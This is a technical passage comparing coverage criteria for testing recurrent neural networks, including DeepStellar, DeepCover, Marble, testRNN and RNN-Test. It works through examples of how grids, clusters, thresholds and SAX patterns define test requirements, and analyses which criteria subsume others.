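A finer grid also makes the two criteria more similar. The MNIST model has nearly ten transitions per state at (3, 10) but only 1.1 at (6, 40). Most states in the finer grid have a single recorded outgoing transition, so a test that visits one of these states and continues as the training data did also covers its transition.

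Du and colleagues measured the coverage of the same 100 correctly transcribed recordings on three grids for DeepSpeech 0.1.1:

| (k, m) | Basic state | Weighted state | Basic transition | Weighted transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| (6, 10) | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| (6, 20) | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The earlier DeepCruiser experiments show the same effect. With three dimensions, the coverage of 100 recordings fell from 26.1% to 5.5% when $m$ rose from 10 to 100. A coverage rate therefore means little unless $k$ and $m$ are reported, and testers can compare two suites only on the same grid.

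There is no agreed way to choose the settings. For their coverage experiments, Du and colleagues preferred grids that were sensitive to small changes in the input. They measured the similarity of two inputs as the number of states visited by both, divided by the number visited by at least one. In the DeepCruiser experiments, they compared recordings with copies altered so slightly that the words should sound the same to a listener. With $m = 10$, the similarity was at least 0.3 for more than 90% of the pairs. With $m = 100$, it was at most 0.1 for more than 85% of them. The finer grid separates inputs better, but many of the differences it registers may not matter.

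Omlin and Giles used a more principled rule, trying increasing values of $q$ and keeping the first machine that classified every training string correctly. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, these machines misclassified 0.02% of random strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41% for machines from finer grids that also fitted the training data. The advantage disappeared when the networks were trained on only 50 strings. Testers cannot apply this rule directly to DeepStellar, because its Markov chain does not predict the network's outputs.

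### Requirements taken from the training data

Basic state and transition coverage require tests to reach only the states and transitions observed in the training runs used to build the model. Those runs therefore satisfy both criteria, and every requirement can be met if testers may use any valid input.

A particular search may still fail to meet all of DeepStellar's basic criteria. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) generates tests by altering existing inputs, and small changes to a few inputs may never lead to some of the states. If such a search stops short of 100% coverage, the cause is the search or its starting inputs. Criteria whose requirements come from chosen thresholds or fixed ranges need a separate check for requirements that no input can meet.

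The drawback of this guarantee is that the basic criteria favor test suites that resemble the training data. The MNIST LSTM classifies 99.69% of its training images correctly. A tester who reused all 60,000 would get complete coverage but find fewer than 200 errors, all on images the developers already had.

### Clusters instead of boxes

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) argue that a fixed grid and PCA can lose patterns that matter to the network's behaviour. PCA keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, but the output may depend on other directions. Suppose one hidden unit ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, a second varies independently between −0.05 and 0.05, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second. With $k = 1$, PCA discards the second unit, so every abstract state contains vectors for both answers.

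DeepCover instead groups the recorded vectors by k-means clustering, and each group becomes an abstract state. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. A test vector may lie far outside the training data. If it falls in a group at the edge and is farther from that group's centre than the group's most distant border with a neighbour, DeepCover creates a new state for it.

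To choose the number of groups, Golshanrad and Faghih look at where the training runs end. Purity is the share of runs whose predicted label is the most common one in their final state. Richness is the average number of runs per final state. They combine the two as

$$\text{goodness} = \text{purity}^{10} \times \text{richness}.$$

On an LSTM for MNIST, DeepCover's 25 states have a purity of 93% and a goodness of about 1,237, while the DeepStellar grid's 655 states have a purity of 76% and a goodness of about 11. On an LSTM for spoken commands, the grid has 187,660 states. Its purity is higher than DeepCover's (99% against 93%), but its goodness is lower (1.2 against 129). With a fixed set of training runs, richness rises as the number of final states falls, so the measure favours small models by design.

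The comparison may also understate what a grid can do, because its grid for a GRU trained on MNIST had only seven states, too few to separate ten digits. DeepStellar's own model of an MNIST GRU has 606 states at (3, 10).

DeepCover has six coverage criteria, all based on the state in which a test ends:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Basic final state | Share of the training runs' final states in which some test ends |
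| New final state | Share of the model's other states in which some test ends |
| Out-of-boundary final state | Number of newly created states in which some test ends |
| Basic label and final state | Share of the training runs' pairs of predicted label and final state that the tests repeat |
| Weighted basic label and final state | The same, with common pairs counting for more |
| Weighted label and final state | Sum over all pairs that the tests produce, with rare and new pairs counting for more |

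In the four-state example, the training traces end in $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_1$. The test $s_0, s_1, s_1$ ends in $s_1$, so its basic final state coverage is 1/3. The shorter test $s_0, s_1$ would score the same, because these criteria depend only on the final state. They are better suited to a classifier that gives one answer at the end of a sequence than to a speech recogniser that produces output throughout.

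The out-of-boundary criterion and the last criterion in the table have no upper limit, so no test suite can satisfy them. The published figures imply that training runs end in 24 of the 25 states in the MNIST LSTM's model, which leaves new final state coverage with only one requirement. Training runs end in all 25 states of the spoken-command LSTM's model, so there the criterion has no requirements and its formula divides by zero.

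### Splitting states where it matters

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts with a single abstract state and splits it only where the model is inaccurate. It aims to estimate robustness, which here means the probability that the output stays the same when a random substitute replaces one element of the input. *Marble* defines no coverage criteria, but testers could apply state and transition coverage to its abstract states.

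In the published example, a network judges film reviews, and one abstract state contains three vectors, each of which can be followed by the word "the", "that" or "this". If the next word is chosen at random from these, the probabilities of a negative and a positive output are (1/3, 2/3) for two of the vectors and (2/3, 1/3) for the third. Their average is (4/9, 5/9), and the mean squared distance from it is 4/81, or about 0.049. This exceeds the example's limit of 1/27, about 0.037, so the algorithm divides the state.

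The algorithm first uses k-means to separate the probabilities into two groups, which puts the two identical vectors together. It then uses a classifier to draw a boundary between the groups in the space of hidden states, so that the model can also place new vectors. The algorithm rebuilds the model and continues until no state exceeds the limit.

Marble splits states only where needed, so it can keep more dimensions than a grid. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, the researchers kept 32 dimensions and obtained between 3,541 and 13,494 states, depending on the limit. A grid with only two intervals for each of those dimensions would have 4.3 billion boxes. Like DeepStellar, Marble applies PCA first, so it can lose the same information at that stage.

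K-means starts from random centres, and Du and colleagues warn that the resulting states may vary between runs. Testers who use Marble or DeepCover should therefore save the abstraction and reuse it, because otherwise two teams with the same network and data could have different test requirements.

### Paths that no input can produce

An abstract model can contain a path that the network could never follow, even though each transition in the path occurred. Suppose the toy network from earlier, whose new state is $\max(0, \text{old state} + \text{input})$, receives only inputs between −3 and 3, and its only training sequence is six 3s. The recorded states are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Dividing this range into three equal intervals gives the abstract states A (0 to 6), B (6 to 12) and C (12 to 18), with border values assigned to the higher interval.

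The training run moves from A to B and from B to C, so the model contains the path A, B, C. It gives each step a probability of 1/2, so the path from A has a probability of 1/4. But the real network cannot follow this path, because it would have to go from below 6 to at least 12 in two steps, and two inputs can add at most 6. The training run enters B at 6 and leaves it from 9, but the model merges these two values, so a run in the model can arrive at one and depart from the other.

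This does not affect the coverage rates above, since testers calculate them from real runs and count only single transitions. It matters if they use the model to plan tests or require longer sequences, as Chow did for state machines. The toy model allows eight pairs of successive transitions, but A to B followed by B to C is infeasible. Testers can avoid the problem by requiring only pairs that occurred in the training runs.

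The model can also lack transitions that real inputs produce. In Du and colleagues' LSTM results for Marble, 8% to 45% of the transitions in unseen test data were missing from the refined models. None of DeepStellar's five criteria counts a new transition between two known states. The transition criteria count only transitions that occurred in training, and boundary coverage counts only new states. Golshanrad and Faghih count new transitions, but only as one of six signals in a separate tool that predicts errors while the network is in use.

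## Which criteria measure gates, memory values and patterns over time?

Two tools, testRNN and RNN-Test, measure the gates and memory values of an LSTM directly, without grouping vectors into abstract states. testRNN summarises each vector in one or two numbers. Its boundary coverage requires extreme values, its step-wise coverage requires large changes between successive steps, and its temporal coverage requires every pattern in a list to appear over a longer span of steps. RNN-Test measures each unit separately. Its hidden state coverage requires each unit to have the largest value in its vector at some point, and its cell state coverage requires each cell value to fall in each of five ranges.

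### Summing up a vector

Huang, Sun and colleagues defined testRNN's three criteria in *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They revised the paper until 2021 and renamed it *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*. The definitions below follow the last version.

For the hidden state, they add up the positive elements and the negative elements separately:

$$\xi_t^{+} = \sum_{h_t(i) > 0} h_t(i), \qquad \xi_t^{-} = \sum_{h_t(i) < 0} h_t(i)$$

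A single sum would be close to zero whenever strong positive and negative values cancelled out. Gate values are never negative, so for the forget gate they take the mean over the layer's $n$ units:

$$\bar f_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_t(i)$$

A mean near 1 indicates that the layer keeps almost all of its old cell state. The change in the hidden state from one step to the next is

$$\Delta\xi_t = |\xi_t^{+} - \xi_{t-1}^{+}| + |\xi_t^{-} - \xi_{t-1}^{-}|.$$

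A layer with four units shows how these summaries behave:

| Step | Hidden state | Positive sum | Negative sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, −0.2, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 (from all zeros) |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.5 |

At step 2 the first unit falls by 0.5 and the third rises by 0.5, but the recorded change is zero.

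### Boundary coverage and step-wise coverage

Both criteria have one requirement per time step. testRNN first rescales a summary so that the lowest reference value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$N_m(\xi) = \frac{\xi - \xi_{\min}}{\xi_{\max} - \xi_{\min}}$$

In the published settings, a test meets the boundary requirement for step $t$ if $N_m(\bar f_t) \geq 0.8$, and the step-wise requirement if $N_m(\Delta\xi_t) \geq 0.6$. For example, if the mean forget gate value ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 in training, the boundary threshold would be a mean of 0.82. Testers can apply the same criteria to the other gates or to the cell state.

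The first release of testRNN, which Huang and colleagues described in June 2019, used the names gate coverage and cell coverage and had no rescaling. Its thresholds for the digit classifier were 0.85 for the mean forget gate and 6 for the change in the hidden state. No test could exceed the threshold of 6 on a layer with three units, because the two sums together could never change by more than that. Rescaling makes one threshold usable on layers of different sizes.

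For the digit classifier, the later experiments cover only rows 4 to 24 of each image, where the digits are. Boundary and step-wise coverage therefore have 21 requirements each.

The published settings give boundary coverage only an upper threshold, so a test suite can reach 100% without including a step where the layer discards most of its memory. A tester would need to add a lower threshold to cover such steps.

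The requirements may also be infeasible, because the same threshold applies at every step, even if no training run came near it at that step. The tool's targeted search still met every boundary requirement on all four networks tested. It met every step-wise requirement on three of them, but only 58% on the film-review network.

### Temporal coverage, worked through

Temporal coverage turns a summary's values over time into a short string of symbols and requires the tests to produce every possible string. *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2003) introduced the conversion method, SAX, for searching and comparing large collections of time series.

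Suppose that a tester follows the positive sum of a large hidden layer over 20 steps. The procedure is:

1. Cut the 20 steps into five segments of four and average the values in each.
2. Subtract the mean found in the training data and divide by the standard deviation. In this example, they are 10 and 4.
3. Replace each result with a symbol. With three symbols, Lin and colleagues' table puts the borders at −0.43 and 0.43, so lower values become a, middle values b and higher values c.

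| Segment | Positive sum at each step | Average | Normalised | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | −1.25 | a |
| 2 | 13, 15, 17, 15 | 15 | 1.25 | c |
| 3 | 12, 10, 8, 10 | 10 | 0 | b |
| 4 | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6 | −1 | a |
| 5 | 10, 11, 11, 12 | 11 | 0.25 | b |

The test produces the pattern acbab. Each of the five segments can have any of three symbols, which gives $3^5 = 243$ patterns, so this test alone scores 1/243, or about 0.4%. In general, with a set of symbols $\Gamma$ and $w$ segments, the requirements are all the strings

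$$\ell_1 \ell_2 \ldots \ell_w, \qquad \ell_j \in \Gamma,$$

and there are $|\Gamma|^w$ of them. Following the negative sum as well would add another 243.

Averaging keeps the list of patterns short. Using one symbol for each of the 20 steps would give $3^{20}$ patterns, about 3.5 billion. The first release of testRNN used one symbol per step, but it had only two symbols and a span of six steps, which made 64 patterns.

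testRNN departs from SAX in one important way. Lin and colleagues normalise each series by its own mean and standard deviation before averaging, because they want to compare shapes regardless of level. After that, the five segment averages must themselves average to zero, so they cannot all be below −0.43 or all above 0.43. The patterns aaaaa and ccccc would be infeasible. testRNN uses the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so a run whose values stay low throughout can produce aaaaa.

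The borders at −0.43 and 0.43 divide a normal distribution into three equally likely parts. Even if the segment averages follow that distribution, the 243 patterns are not equally likely. A hidden state usually carries over much of its value from one segment to the next, so patterns such as aabbb should be common and patterns such as acaca rare. Some of the rare patterns may be infeasible, and neither SAX nor testRNN provides a way to identify which.

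### How testRNN searches for missing requirements

testRNN alters its seed inputs in a way that suits the data. For images and video it adds random noise. For film reviews it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words. For molecules, which the network reads as strings of characters, it writes the same molecule with its atoms in a different order.

Random changes may never meet the harder requirements, so the later version adds a genetic search, a method that repeatedly varies a group of candidates and keeps the best. Huang and colleagues measure how far a test $x$ is from an unmet requirement with

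$$J_{BC}(x) = \alpha_{\max} - N_m(\bar f_t), \qquad J_{SC}(x) = \alpha_{SC} - N_m(\Delta\xi_t), \qquad J_{TC}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{w} \mathrm{dist}(z_j, u_j).$$

Here $\alpha_{\max}$ and $\alpha_{SC}$ are the thresholds 0.8 and 0.6, $z_j$ is the normalised average of segment $j$, and $u_j$ is the interval for the required symbol. The function dist gives the gap between the value and the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the value is inside. A test meets the requirement when its distance is zero or less.

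For example, suppose the target is bbcca and the closest existing test produced acbab. Its five gaps are 0.82, 0.82, 0.43, 1.43 and 0.68, which add up to a distance of 4.18. If a changed version of the test raises the fourth segment's average from 6 to 8, the normalised value goes from −1 to −0.5. The symbol is still a, but the distance falls to 3.68, so the search can detect progress before any symbol changes.

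The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the existing test that is closest to the requirement.
2. Rank the current candidates by distance and keep the best $k$.
3. Make $n$ random changes to each of these, and put the results together with the $k$ originals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a candidate meets the requirement or the search reaches its limit on repetitions.

Since the originals stay in the group, the best distance never gets worse. Many genetic searches also combine parts of two candidates, but testRNN doesn't, because half of one review joined to half of another may make no sense. Huang and colleagues call the result essentially a greedy search. It can get stuck when every small change increases the distance, even if a larger change would succeed.

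The published algorithm counts every generated test towards coverage, but a test can fail the oracle only if it lies within a fixed distance of its seed. An input altered beyond that distance can therefore raise the coverage rate but cannot reveal a fault.

In the first release, Huang and colleagues deliberately did not use their criteria as targets. They cited Chilenski and Miller's advice against "gaming" a criterion, which fits the aviation practice of writing tests from requirements and measuring coverage afterwards. The genetic search gives up that separation to reach higher coverage.

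### RNN-Test's two criteria

In *RNN-Test*, Guo and colleagues start from the way a language model uses its hidden state to choose the next word. They argue that the largest element of the vector probably determines the prediction, so each element should be the largest at some point in testing. Their formula for hidden state coverage is

$$\mathrm{HS\_C} = \frac{|\{e : e \in h,\ h \in H,\ e = \max(h)\}|}{T \times L \times B \times E},$$

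where $H$ contains all the hidden-state vectors $h$, $T$ is the number of time steps, $L$ the number of layers, $B$ the number of inputs that run together as a batch, and $E$ the number of units in a layer.

Taken literally for one batch, this formula gives the same score whatever the inputs. Each vector has one largest element, barring ties, so the score is always $1/E$, or 0.5% for layers of 200 units. It can rise only if the tester keeps a record over successive batches. Each batch then adds at most 0.5 percentage points, so full coverage would take at least 200 batches. Guo and colleagues report that the values are always very low and attribute this to the difficulty of raising them with a few inputs.

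An input's position in a batch has no meaning, so it makes more sense to drop $B$ and count each unit once per step and layer. Two layers of 200 units over ten steps then give 4,000 requirements, and each input meets 20 of them.

The argument for using the maximum is also weak, because a unit's influence depends on its weight in the next layer as well as on its value. If two units have values 0.5 and 0.4 and output weights 0.1 and 2, the unit with the smaller value contributes 0.8 and the other contributes 0.05. A unit at −0.95 can also have a strong effect, although its value will almost never be the maximum.

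Cell state coverage concerns how much context an LSTM retains. It applies tanh to each cell value and divides the range from −1 to 1 into five sections. For each section $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS\_C}_i = \frac{|\{e : e \in c,\ c \in C,\ \tanh(e) \in \mathrm{sec}_i\}|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ contains all the cell-state vectors $c$ and $|C|$ is the number of values in them. Each value falls in exactly one section, so the five scores for a single input add up to 100%. Several inputs together can bring all five towards 100%. Most values fall in the middle of the range, and Guo and colleagues expect the sections at the ends to lead to less-explored behaviour.

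If the five sections are equally wide, the top one starts at 0.6, which corresponds to a cell value of about 0.69. Cell values of 0.7 and 7 therefore meet the same requirement, although a forget gate of 0.5 would reduce 0.7 to 0.35, which is below the top section, and 7 to 3.5, which is still in it.

RNN-Test searches for inputs using gradients instead of random changes. It picks uncovered elements that are close to being covered and changes the input in the direction that increases their values most. For text, it enlarges the change until the nearest word in the vocabulary differs from the original.

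Hidden state coverage and cell state coverage, as defined, are not special cases of the boundary coverage of Huang and colleagues, who describe them that way. Boundary coverage compares a summary of the whole layer with a fixed threshold, while hidden state coverage compares units with one another. Cell state coverage uses five sections, and three of them are not at a boundary.

### What each criterion discards

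The next table compares the criteria for one layer of 128 units over 21 steps, counting RNN-Test's requirements without the batch.

| Criterion | Requirements | Settings besides the range of steps | Main information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 21 | Threshold | Individual gates, order |
| Step-wise | 21 | Threshold | Changes that cancel out, direction of change |
| Temporal | 243 per curve | Symbols, borders, segments | Individual units, jumps within a segment |
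| Hidden state | 2,688 | None | Size of the values, order |
| Cell state | 13,440 | Section borders | Size within a section, order |

The sums in testRNN can hide a change in the one unit that matters. Suppose a single unit records that a bracket is open, and its value drops from 0.9 to 0 before the closing bracket. In the temporal example, this would change the normalised sum by only 0.9/4, or about 0.23, which is often too little to change the symbol. The mean forget gate has the same weakness, because a layer with half its gates at 1 and half at 0 has the same mean as one with every gate at 0.5.

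Averaging over time hides sudden jumps. The fourth segment above has the values 7, 6, 6 and 5, but 0, 12, 0 and 12 would have the same average and produce the same symbol. *ABBA* (2020), which introduces an alternative to SAX, criticizes segment averages in general for failing to represent a series' extreme points. Step-wise coverage does register jumps, but it doesn't require two jumps to occur in a particular order.

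Hidden state coverage records which unit was largest at each step, but not which was largest at the previous step. For example, suppose a layer has two units and is run on two tests of four steps each. The largest unit is 1, 2, 1, 2 in one test and 2, 1, 2, 1 in the other. Together the tests reach 100% coverage, although neither unit is ever largest for two steps in a row. Cell state coverage has the same limitation, because each of its requirements also concerns a single step.

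### Thresholds and inputs of different lengths

A continuous value has no natural list of items to cover, so someone has to create one. Kim and colleagues give the example of Surprise Adequacy, which measures how unlike the training data a test is. To turn it into a coverage criterion, its designers had to set a lower and an upper bound and divide the range between them into sections. The thresholds, symbols and sections in testRNN and RNN-Test serve the same purpose, and changing them changes the result. Using four symbols instead of three would raise the number of temporal patterns from 243 to 1,024, while keeping three symbols but using ten segments instead of five would raise it to 59,049. Huang and colleagues kept their settings fixed in all experiments and note that looser settings need fewer tests.

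RNN-Test sets its sections without using the training data. This saves work and avoids tying the requirements to that data, but a unit whose values range widely gets the same sections as one whose values barely change.

As with MC/DC between time steps, requirements tied to a time step suit images better than text. testRNN's film-review network takes 500 steps, and shorter reviews are padded with zeros at the start. The experiments cover steps 400 to 500. A 30-word review occupies only the last 30 steps, so at step 450 the input is still zeros, which cause very little activity. Only longer reviews are likely to meet the requirements there. When the researchers counted how often tests met each requirement, they found a clear pattern over the rows of the digits but none over the words of the reviews, where an informative word can appear anywhere.

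RNN-Test instead adjusts $T$ to the length of each input. This avoids setting requirements that short inputs cannot reach, but the total number of requirements then varies with input length, as it does with unrolling.

Temporal coverage could adapt more easily, because SAX reduces a series of any length to the same number of segments. A 20-word review and a 40-word review would both produce five symbols, but each symbol would cover four words in the first review and eight in the second. The same pattern would then describe changes at different speeds.

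Another option is to count a requirement as covered if any step meets it. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues describes two such criteria from FalsifyAI, a tool for networks that control physical systems. One counts the neurons that are active at least once within a time window, and the other counts those that stay active for a given duration. *LeCov* (2024) similarly counts neurons of a language model that are among the most active in their layer for at least one step of generating an answer. The number of requirements then stays the same for any sequence length, though longer sequences still meet them more easily. The duration criterion also distinguishes a brief peak from a sustained value, which neither a maximum nor a segment average can do.

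## Which criteria for neural networks are stronger than which?

One criterion is reliably stronger than another when both divide up the same recorded values and the first divides them more finely or over longer sequences. Most other published rankings of neural-network criteria either have small counterexamples or need settings that the experiments did not use. This largely supports Kim and colleagues' expectation that most pairs would be incomparable. The main ranking for recurrent networks puts testRNN's temporal coverage at the top, above DeepStellar's state and transition coverage, but in testRNN's experiments, a suite that satisfied all three of the tool's criteria visited only 78% of DeepStellar's abstract states.

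### Neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage

Sun and colleagues support their ranking of feed-forward criteria with nine lemmas and a theorem. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same definition of "weaker" for its own diagram of the criteria.

The simplest lemma is that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. Sign-sign coverage pairs each neuron in the second hidden layer or later, as a decision, with each neuron in the previous layer, as a condition. For each pair, it requires two tests that give the decision neuron opposite signs, and the test that gives it a positive sign activates it. If the tester leaves out pairs that involve the input layer, neurons in the first hidden layer are never decisions, but they are still conditions, which must also change sign. A suite that satisfies sign-sign coverage therefore activates every hidden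 neuron.

Full neuron coverage does not guarantee sign-sign coverage. In the published six-neuron example, the input (0, 1) activates A1, A3, B1 and B3, and the input (0, −1) activates A2, B2 and B3, so together they give 100% neuron coverage. But all three first-layer neurons change sign from one input to the other. Sign-sign coverage allows only one to change, so the pair meets none of its nine requirements.

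The lemma assumes an activation threshold of zero. A neuron whose sum moves from −0.1 to 0.1 can meet its sign-sign requirements without ever exceeding a threshold of 0.5.

The lemma also does not apply to incomplete suites, which can score higher on sign-sign coverage than on neuron coverage. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of ten neurons followed by five layers of one neuron each. A suite could cover all 100 pairs between the two large layers while the last five neurons stay negative. Its sign-sign coverage would be 88% (100 of 114 pairs), but its neuron coverage would be only 80% (20 of 25 neurons).

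Sun and colleagues say that a similar argument works for value-sign coverage, and it does for decision neurons. But condition neurons keep their signs under this criterion, so a neuron in the first hidden layer could stay negative in every test unless the tester includes pairs with the input layer.

### One value function for each section

The lemmas about value changes depend on a function $g$, the tester's rule for what counts as a change in a neuron's value. Sun and colleagues prove that multisection neuron coverage is weaker than sign-value coverage "for a suitable function g". Their $g$ is true when the second test puts the decision neuron's output in a particular section of its training range. If no test reaches that section, no pair of tests can meet the requirement.

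This argument applies to one section at a time, and a single $g$ cannot work for all of them. If a decision neuron has only one neuron in the layer before it, sign-value coverage has one requirement for the pair, and two tests are enough to meet it. These tests give the decision neuron two values, which fall in at most two sections. If the range has five sections, at least three remain empty whatever $g$ is.

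A tester would need five versions of sign-value coverage, each with its own $g$, to guarantee five-section coverage of the decision neurons. A thousand sections would take a thousand versions. Neuron boundary coverage with only an upper bound needs one $g$ because it has one requirement per neuron. The same is true of top-k coverage, where $g$ applies to the condition neuron.

Choosing $g$ in this way copies the weaker criterion's requirement into the stronger one, so we can learn little from the lemmas about the criteria the researchers measured. In the experiments on handwritten digits, $g$ for sign-value coverage required the decision neuron's value to at least double. For value-value coverage, the researchers did not specify the function for the condition neuron. The lemma that places top-k coverage below value-value coverage depends on that function, so it does not apply to those tests.

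Another lemma ranks neuron coverage as weaker than multisection coverage, provided that each neuron's training range is not just zero. This holds for ReLU with two or more sections, because a value in the top section must be positive. It fails with one section, because an inactive neuron's output of zero would fill that section. It also fails for tanh, the usual activation function in recurrent networks. If a unit's output ranged from −0.9 to −0.1 in training, tests can fill every section without activating the unit.

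### Covering every activation pattern

An activation pattern records the sign of every hidden neuron for one input. Safety coverage requires a test for each pattern that some input can produce. Sun and colleagues conclude that sign-sign coverage is weaker than safety coverage because it covers only some of the patterns.

One infeasible pair is enough to break this theorem. Suppose a network has an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons in successive layers, with the sums

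$$A = x - 0.5, \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(A) + 1.$$

B is always positive, so only two patterns are possible. The tests $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.8$ produce both, which gives 100% safety coverage. Sign-sign coverage requires B to change sign, so its rate is 0%.

The theorem becomes true if only feasible sign-sign requirements count. Each feasible requirement has a pair of inputs that meets it, and a suite with full safety coverage contains a test with the same pattern as each input in that pair. Sign-sign coverage depends only on signs, so these two tests also meet the requirement. This proof does not work for the three criteria that involve value changes, because inputs with the same signs can have different values.

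Removing infeasible requirements creates a new problem lower in the ranking, because tests can then satisfy sign-sign coverage without activating every neuron that can be activated. Suppose the first hidden layer has two identical neurons, each with the sum $x - 0.5$, and the next layer has one neuron, whose sum adds their outputs and subtracts 0.4. The two identical neurons always change sign together, so sign-sign coverage has no feasible requirements here. The single test $x = 0.2$ therefore satisfies it without activating any of the three neurons, although $x = 0.8$ would activate all of them.

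If all pairs count, neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, but sign-sign coverage is not weaker than safety coverage. If only feasible pairs count, neuron coverage is no longer weaker than sign-sign coverage, and sign-sign coverage becomes weaker than safety coverage. Frankl and Weyuker found the same kind of change in data-flow criteria for ordinary programs. Feasible neuron coverage is still weaker than safety coverage, since any neuron that some input can activate is positive in at least one pattern. But safety coverage is rarely practical. The digit classifier with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons can have up to $2^{152}$ patterns, and Sun and colleagues describe full coverage as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can achieve it efficiently in general.

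### Finer partitions

Many comparisons between state-based criteria for recurrent networks depend on whether one division of the hidden-state vectors refines another, meaning that each abstract state in the first lies entirely inside one abstract state in the second. If it does, state coverage on the finer division subsumes state coverage on the coarser one, as long as both lists of abstract states come from the same training runs.

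This holds because every coarse state on the list contains some training vector, and that vector also lies in a fine state inside the coarse one. That fine state is therefore on the finer list, so a suite that visits every listed fine state also visits the coarse state. The same argument works for transitions, because each recorded step belongs to one fine transition and one coarse transition.

For DeepStellar's grids, the rule applies when the finer grid keeps at least as many PCA directions ($k$) and its number of intervals ($m$) is a multiple of the coarser grid's. The first three directions are the same whether the tester keeps three or six. Full coverage at $(k, m) = (6, 10)$ therefore guarantees full coverage at $(3, 10)$ and $(3, 5)$, but not at $(3, 20)$, because a box in the $(6, 10)$ grid can span several boxes in the $(3, 20)$ grid.

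Dividing a range into more intervals does not by itself make a criterion stronger. Suppose values range from 0 to 12. The values 2, 3.5, 8.5 and 10 cover all four intervals if the range is divided into quarters, but if it is divided into thirds, none of them falls in the middle interval, from 4 to 8.

Marble's method satisfies the rule because it splits existing states. DeepCover's clusters generally do not, because if a tester runs k-means once with 10 groups and again with 25, a new group may contain parts of several old ones.

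A test suite can have a higher coverage rate on a finer division of states than on the coarser division it refines. For example, if one coarse state contains nine fine states and another contains one, a suite that visits only the nine covers 90% of the fine states but 50% of the coarse ones. Real grids are this uneven because only the boxes visited during training are counted.

### Longer sequences

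A similar rule applies to longer sequences of states. For ordinary software testing, *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed, 2022) compares 14 criteria for finite-state machines. State coverage is the weakest in its main chain, transition coverage subsumes it, and coverage of all pairs of successive transitions subsumes transition coverage. The general form, known in industry as N-switch coverage, requires tests to cover every sequence of N + 1 successive transitions.

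They justify the last step in the chain by saying that a suite covering every pair must also cover every transition. This is true only if every transition belongs to a pair. For example, a machine with a single transition, from its start state to its end state, has no pairs, so an empty suite satisfies pair coverage.

The same can happen in a recurrent network if one training input has only a single step. For recorded sequences, coverage of longer sequences subsumes coverage of shorter ones if every required short sequence is part of a required longer one. This condition holds when every training run is at least as long as the longer sequences, because a tester can then extend any shorter sequence by a step at one end. It always holds for images read in 28 rows. For text with very short inputs, a tester can preserve the ranking by also requiring the short sequences that can't be extended.

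The reverse fails on the four-state model used earlier to explain DeepStellar. Its three training traces contain six transitions and six sequences of two transitions. The tests $s_0, s_1, s_1, s_0, s_1, s_3, s_3$ and $s_0, s_1, s_2$ cover all six transitions but only four of the six two-transition sequences, because neither test contains $s_1, s_1, s_2$ or $s_0, s_1, s_0$.

A criterion that uses long paths is not always stronger than one that uses short paths. Prime path coverage requires the longest paths that do not repeat a state, except that a path may end where it began. Rechtberger and colleagues show that it does not subsume coverage of transition pairs, because it never requires a test to visit the same state three times in a row. A recurrent network may often do this, such as when it reads the blank rows of an image.

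### Weighted and boundary coverage

If every weight is positive, weighted and basic state coverage are equivalent at 100%, and each subsumes the other, because missing any state lowers both scores. DeepStellar's default weights are all positive, because training visited every state in the model. The same applies to transitions. Below 100%, the weighted and basic rates can differ widely, as with the speech recordings that scored 99.7% weighted and 67.9% basic.

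Other weights may not preserve the equivalence. If the inverted weights that Du and colleagues tried are one minus the default weights, a transition with probability 1 has weight zero, and a suite can reach 100% without covering it. On a fine grid, many states have only one recorded outgoing transition, so this could affect most of the model.

N-step boundary coverage is a stronger criterion when n is larger, since the boxes within six steps of the model include all those within three. Coverage rates need not follow this order, because a test suite might visit only boxes four to six steps away.

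A tester who changes the grid must also change $n$. Doubling the number of intervals halves the width of each step. Every coarse box within $n$ steps of the model contains a fine box within $2n$ steps, so when all boxes are counted, $2n$-step coverage on the fine grid subsumes $n$-step coverage on the coarse grid.

Boundary coverage and basic state coverage are incomparable. The training runs satisfy basic state coverage but not boundary coverage, because they visit every state in the model but no box outside it. The toy network, whose training states 0 to 18 form the intervals A, B and C, gives an example of the reverse. If it accepted an input of 20, one step would take it from 0 to 20, just beyond C. That test would satisfy boundary coverage by visiting the only feasible box within one step of the model, but it would not satisfy basic state coverage, because it would miss B and C.

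### testRNN's ranking

Huang and colleagues make the following claims about recurrent networks:

- Temporal coverage is stronger than boundary coverage, step-wise coverage, neuron coverage and MC/DC between time steps.
- Boundary coverage is stronger than basic state coverage.
- Step-wise coverage is stronger than basic transition coverage.
- Boundary coverage and step-wise coverage are incomparable, as are neuron coverage and step-wise coverage.

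Their argument starts from the curves that an LSTM's gates and hidden state follow over time. Temporal coverage explores the possible shapes of a curve, while the other criteria concern single values or changes. They rank DeepStellar's criteria lower because its Markov chain is an abstraction of the hidden-state curves. They don't formally prove the ranking, and claim it only under "ideal parameter settings".

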